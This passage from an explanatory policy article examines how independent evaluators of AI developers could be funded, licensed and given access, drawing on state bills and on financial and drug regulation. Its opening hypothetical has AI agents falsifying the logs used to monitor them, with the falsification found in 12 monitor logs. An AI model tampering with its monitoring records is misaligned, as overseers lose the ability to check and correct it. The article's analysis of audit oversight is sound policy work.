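1. Before testing, the IVO records a plan to compare the 96 transcripts with the monitors' logs. An oversight body agrees that the request is proportionate.
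2. OpenAI objects that the logs would reveal how its monitors work, and offers a written summary. The IVO replies that a summary can't show tampering. An arbitration authority makes a binding decision that OpenAI must let the IVO read the logs on its premises.
3. The IVO finds the false version in 12 of the monitors' logs.
4. OpenAI disputes five of the cases and says that the differences came from a formatting error.
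5. The fund's administrator appoints a panel of one or more other IVOs, which had no part in the first evaluation. The panel accepts OpenAI's explanation for the five cases and upholds the other seven.
6. OpenAI repairs its logging. The IVO tests the repair and checks that it hasn't caused new problems. Any remaining disagreement stays on the record.

OpenAI and the oversight body would receive the full report. The relevant regulator would also receive it, because the problem needed fixing. The arbitration authority and the panel would see only the parts they needed. Standards bodies would learn, without OpenAI being named, that agents can falsify the logs used to monitor them. The public would get a statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limits.

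That statement might not mention the seven cases. Under its current agreement, METR can publish more than this about Anthropic. Compulsory audits could therefore give regulators more information and the public less, unless evaluators also had the right to publish their findings with narrow redactions.

If OpenAI no longer had the logs, the IVO could report "insufficient evidence". Kalkar and colleagues want this to be a valid result so that a company can't pass by withholding information. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor credible and complete data on time, which delayed later audits.

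An inconclusive result would put pressure on a company only if it had consequences. Kalkar and colleagues leave those consequences to regulators, courts, insurers and customers, because they think an IVO should supply evidence rather than verdicts. If regulators let a company release its model despite an inconclusive result, the company would still benefit from withholding the logs.

Speed is another problem. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to figures that Kalkar and colleagues cite. Bidding, arbitration, a second opinion and a retest could easily take longer. The paper doesn't propose deadlines for these steps, so a developer could use the procedure to delay an unwelcome finding until the model was out of date.

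The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent for using an arbitrator to decide access. It requires researchers who want data from large online platforms to show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and it lets a platform propose an alternative. The US state laws compared above create no similar arbitrator for AI audits.

### Lessons from financial auditing

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, and their value collapsed with the housing market. The agencies weren't auditors, but an AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor gives that auditor a similar incentive to be lenient.

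Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the company. After the auditing scandal at Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke accreditation and would use government-approved standards.

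Kalkar and colleagues also cite the PCAOB as a model for their fund. But the PCAOB's compulsory fees pay for the oversight of auditors, while public companies choose and pay their own auditors. Financial auditing is therefore a better precedent for inspections and limits on side business than for a common fund that hires the evaluators.

Drug regulation is a closer comparison. Since 1992 pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and a company that dislikes its reviewer can't hire another. However, the FDA is a government agency, so its example isn't evidence that a fund could manage a market of private evaluators equally well.

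AI auditors also lack the detailed, long-established rules that accountants use to check a company's books. Someone inspecting an AI audit might confirm that the evaluator followed its plan without knowing whether the plan was good. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and the lack of tested methods makes this more likely.

### Who might be shut out, and who might get in

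Strict licensing could exclude small evaluators. Certification, security checks and formal quality controls cost money, and a three-person group can't spread that cost over hundreds of clients. AB 1405 gives licensed accountants an easier route, because they meet its reporting and independence rules mainly by following their existing professional standards. Large accounting firms know how to check internal controls, but they may not be able to find jailbreaks.

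Kalkar and colleagues propose scaling the requirements to an evaluator's size, licensing each evaluator only for specific kinds of work, and letting small groups bid together. This would help specialists in areas such as education or medicine. A small evaluator would still need enough money to prepare bids that it might lose.

A licensing body could also punish critics. SB 813 requires California's agency to write procedures for suspending IVOs, and those procedures must consider conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. This would cover dishonest evaluators, but an official under political pressure could try to use it against outspoken ones. AB 1405 at least gives auditors written notice and a chance to contest their removal. The risk is more obvious at the federal level, where the White House has already asked CAISI's staff to report to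 it informally.

These dangers are smaller if a licence covers only official audits and leaves everyone else free to test and publish. AB 1405 seems to allow this, because it applies to people who act on someone else's behalf to check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An artist who tests an image generator for copied pictures wouldn't have to register.

Kalkar and colleagues also object to the focus on catastrophe. The engrossed Illinois bill sets the same high threshold for a catastrophic risk as California's AI statute, and the harm must come from a single incident. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm could injure hundreds of users one at a time without meeting that definition. Kalkar and colleagues say Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk of a similar size.

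There is a reasonable case for starting with catastrophic risks. Outsiders can often test a public chatbot for harmful advice, but not an unreleased model's ability to help make a weapon, so compulsory access adds more for the weapon test. There are also few qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many uses don't need an IVO. In their example, a model both drafts emails and screens job applicants, and only the screening might need one. Connecticut's pilot covers a wider range of harms, including personal injury and loss of privacy, so it could show whether IVOs are useful for everyday problems.

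Open entry can lead to poor audits. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as drafted because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, its representative warned that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". This criticism is fair, even though business groups often have other reasons to oppose regulation. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, but the statement that California doesn't endorse them appears on the agency's website, so many customers will see only the number.

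Inspecting finished audits would help more than setting very strict entry requirements. A small evaluator could then prove itself through good work, and a large firm that approved everything could lose its licence. But inspectors would need the full audit reports, and Illinois, the only state that requires such audits, gives no public body an explicit right to read them.
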